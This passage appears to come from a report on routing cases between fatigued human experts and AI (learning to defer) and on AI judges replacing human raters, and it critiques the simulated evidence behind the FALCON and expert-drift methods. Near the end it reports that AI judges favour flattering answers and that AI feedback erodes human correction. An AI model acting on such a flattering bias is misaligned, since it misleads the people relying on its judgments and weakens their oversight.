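### Sending cases to whoever is more reliable

A more ambitious approach sends each case to either a person or an AI, depending on which is more likely to be right. Researchers call this learning to defer. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present a system called FALCON that takes into account how many cases the person has already handled. It assumes that accuracy follows a curve with a warm-up and a decline. After n cases,

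accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n/m)² until the peak at case m

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k(n − h))) afterwards

Here h is the point where accuracy has fallen about halfway from the peak to the floor, and k sets how steeply it falls. One of their examples starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%, with k = 0.1. In a session of 200 cases, the peak comes at case 10 and h is 75. The expert would be about 98% accurate after 50 cases and 72% after 100.

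Each case that goes to the expert makes her less accurate on later ones, so FALCON has to plan ahead. If a hard case is coming, it is better to leave the AI an easy one that it would probably get right. The system learns by trial and error to maximise the number of correct answers while keeping the expert's share of cases within limits. To have the AI handle about 40% of cases, Zhang and colleagues set limits of 55% and 65% for the expert. During training, a penalty grows whenever her share is outside these limits.

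FALCON was more accurate than four methods that treat human accuracy as constant, when accuracy was averaged over different divisions of the work between human and AI. It beat the best of them by 3.0 points on a set of everyday images (74.0 against 71.0) and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on three other image datasets. When every method had trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON's lead was 5.0 points with experts who tired quickly and 0.8 points with experts who hardly tired.

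All of the experts who worked with FALCON were simulated, even in the paper's "real-world human studies" section. That section takes a decline from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, reported in a 1997 study of mammogram readers, and applies it to simulated experts looking at images of colon tissue. The simulation also makes every case equally tiring and allows no recovery during a session. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, similarly reduced errors by choosing simulated annotators according to their mood and fatigue. These results show that a system can reduce errors by accounting for fatigue, if fatigue follows the assumed pattern. They are much weaker evidence about workers like the Swedish nurses, whose decisions barely changed over a shift.

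*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that learns from training data how an expert's accuracy changes over time, without assuming a particular curve. The system can also use the results of recent cases it sent to the expert. One test was based on three people from an image-labelling project whose accuracy changed during the session. When their real answers were replayed in order, the system was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than a method that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

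This is closer to real behaviour than FALCON's test, but the researchers had built the accuracy curves used in training from the same people's answers, so the curves already showed roughly when each person would get worse. In the simulated version of the test, withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered the score by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from having the pattern in advance. The test would be harder if people tired at different times than they did in the training curves.

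The paper also mentions nine annotators who passed attention checks but became more than 10 points less accurate in the second half of their session. Some of these declines may be due to chance. A person who is 90% accurate throughout 200 images has slightly under a 1% chance of showing such a decline, so a large enough group will include several people who do.

Mou and colleagues acknowledge two risks. Employers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers, which could make the workers feel more threatened. Human oversight also shrinks because the AI takes over more cases when a person seems unreliable, and a system that rarely requests that person's judgment may not detect that they have recovered. For an agent's actions, waiting until someone is rested is often better than relying on either a tired reviewer or the AI.

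### Judges that don't tire

Replacing human raters with AI judges would remove fatigue, but AI judges make their own errors. The commercial models' preference for flattering answers, for example, was a larger bias than any drift found so far in tired raters, and asking the same model again won't average it out. Mitchell and colleagues add that as developers replace human feedback with AI feedback, less human judgment is left to correct the AI's mistakes.

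AI judges still suit some of the work. Anthropic's automated permission check caught far more planted dangerous commands than people did, and errors in such checks are easy to measure because the right answers are known. For preferences, a developer could use an AI judge for most comparisons and reserve human effort for measuring its bias.

Suppose an AI judge chooses the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. Rested people then judge a random 500 of those pairs and choose the longer answer in 60% of them, while the AI chose it in 70% of the same 500. The developer can subtract 10 points from the overall figure. If the people and the AI disagree on a quarter of the pairs, chance would typically move this correction by about two points in either direction. At five minutes per pair, the people would need about 42 hours in total, or a little over four hours each for ten people. The correction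 applies only to the average, so it can't show which of the other 9,500 labels are wrong.
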